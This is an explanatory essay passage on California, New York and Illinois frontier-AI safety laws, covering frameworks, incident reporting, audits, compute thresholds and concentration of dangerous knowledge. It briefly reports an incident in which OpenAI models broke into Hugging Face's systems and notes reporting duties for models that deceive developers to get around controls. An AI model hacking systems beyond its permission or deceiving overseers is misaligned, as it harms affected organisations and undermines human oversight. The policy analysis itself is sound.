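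A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks and protects unreleased weights from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. In New York, it must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The table lists the main differences.

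| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

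New York's legislators considered audits but left them out of the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Illinois, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, including any failures to comply and the auditor's recommendations. An earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly also barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from making payment depend on the result.

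The audit checks whether a developer is following the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. None of the laws sets a maximum level of danger or requires a license to release a model. They require much less of AI developers than export controls require of centrifuge makers. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $3 million penalty equals about 40 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity, or a private lawsuit that uses the published documents as evidence, could cost a developer far more.

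The reporting rules also have gaps. California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, said adopting the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

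An incident like this can fall outside New York's reporting requirement. In the New York State Senate's text, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. But a break-in that injures nobody and does a few million dollars of damage will often fit none of these categories, even if it is a clear warning of something worse.

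### Frontier models below the threshold

Legislators chose 10^26 operations because the most capable models used to take the most computing power to train, and because a developer can calculate the figure before it knows what the model can do. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026) added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

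This matters because the laws apply their main duties model by model. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the laws require its framework, risk summaries and incident reports to cover only its frontier models. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't legally a frontier model, however capable it is. Illinois encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving such models. Anthropic publishes safety reports for its models anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to.

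The laws' rules for counting computation don't close this gap. The total includes the original training, later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. The definition doesn't mention computation used to train another model whose answers the developer used. So a company could distill a model that took far more than 10^26 operations to train and, on a plain reading, count only its own training.

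backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large data centers. If 10^25 or so operations are enough for a dangerous model, inspectors have many more places to watch. Someone replied that Anthropic's claim was about "most" of its models, and that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold still catches the models that deserve the most attention, at least for now.

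Training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. This assumes that an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, so training would take about 69 million chip-hours. Most startups couldn't afford $140 million, but it is only about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter. Much of the rest of the spending goes on serving customers and on experiments to learn how to train a good model. Once that knowledge spreads, a competitor doesn't have to repeat all the experiments.

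Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models, but also a growing number of ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to oversee a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds. But raising them would exclude more of the efficient models.

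The solution may be to use computation only to decide which models need a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this, followed by tests of a model's abilities, with regular updates to the threshold. A law could also require every large developer to run a few basic tests on each new model, whatever its size, and apply the stricter duties to any model that scores high enough. This would cost more than counting operations, and a developer might be tempted to run the tests badly. Illinois-style audits could help if they covered the tests themselves.

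OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, which is how well a model predicts text after its initial training. He suggested that laboratories use it to limit their own progress until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures but warned that the measure leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning, where models gain much of their coding skill. A model could therefore stay under the limit and still become much better at hacking.

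### Do such rules protect large companies?

Opponents of SB 1047, including Howard and Ng, feared that only big companies with lawyers could comply. A version of this objection still applies to the newer laws. New York's legislators noted in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what the leaders already do adds little to their work, while a newcomer has to do all of it from scratch. The leaders can also influence what later versions require, as OpenAI tried to do in California.

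The main reply is that the laws exempt most newcomers. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework or pay for an audit, even if it trains a frontier model. It does have to publish basic information about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risks. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. If a company that had just passed the revenue threshold hired ten people to comply, at $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6 percent of its revenue, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. Similar laws in different states also make compliance cheaper, and Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state model emerging.

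However, the exemption is based on revenue, which reflects what a company can afford rather than how dangerous its model is. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and avoid the heavier duties. Adding a limit based on spending would fix this without burdening small companies.

The objection is much stronger against rules that restrict who may have a model. Publishing a framework doesn't prevent anyone from competing, but a ban on releasing open weights would leave customers and researchers dependent on a few hosted services. Even voluntary restrictions can favor the powerful. Organizations that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview could repair their software before their competitors could. This is a reason to restrict only narrow abilities for a limited time, and to give early access to badly defended organizations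 as well as important customers.

### The danger of concentrated knowledge

Concentration can be dangerous even if nobody outside the leading companies misuses anything. The Rupture Brief complained that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. Those people could abuse that knowledge or have it stolen. The NSA defends American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it has reasons both to repair a flaw and to exploit it. Its public call to replace the vulnerable cryptography suggests that it chose repair, but outsiders can't check what else it is doing.

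Publishing the attack would end this secrecy, but it would also give criminals and every other intelligence agency the same power. Sharing the remedy is usually safer, and this is possible with cryptography because the replacement already exists and people can adopt it without learning how the attack works. Developers could also let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence, so the public doesn't have to rely only on the companies and one government to judge the danger.

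Many other abilities have no such replacement ready. A hospital that wants to find the flaws in its own software may need the same model that an attacker would use. Withholding the model protects the hospital from some attackers but leaves it dependent on someone else to find its flaws. The longer the model is withheld, the more the leading companies decide who gets protection.

Security researchers partly solve this problem for ordinary software flaws by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Ninety days would be far too short to replace cryptography across the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement gives no date, but the companies could promise to publish their methods once the most important systems have moved to the new standards.
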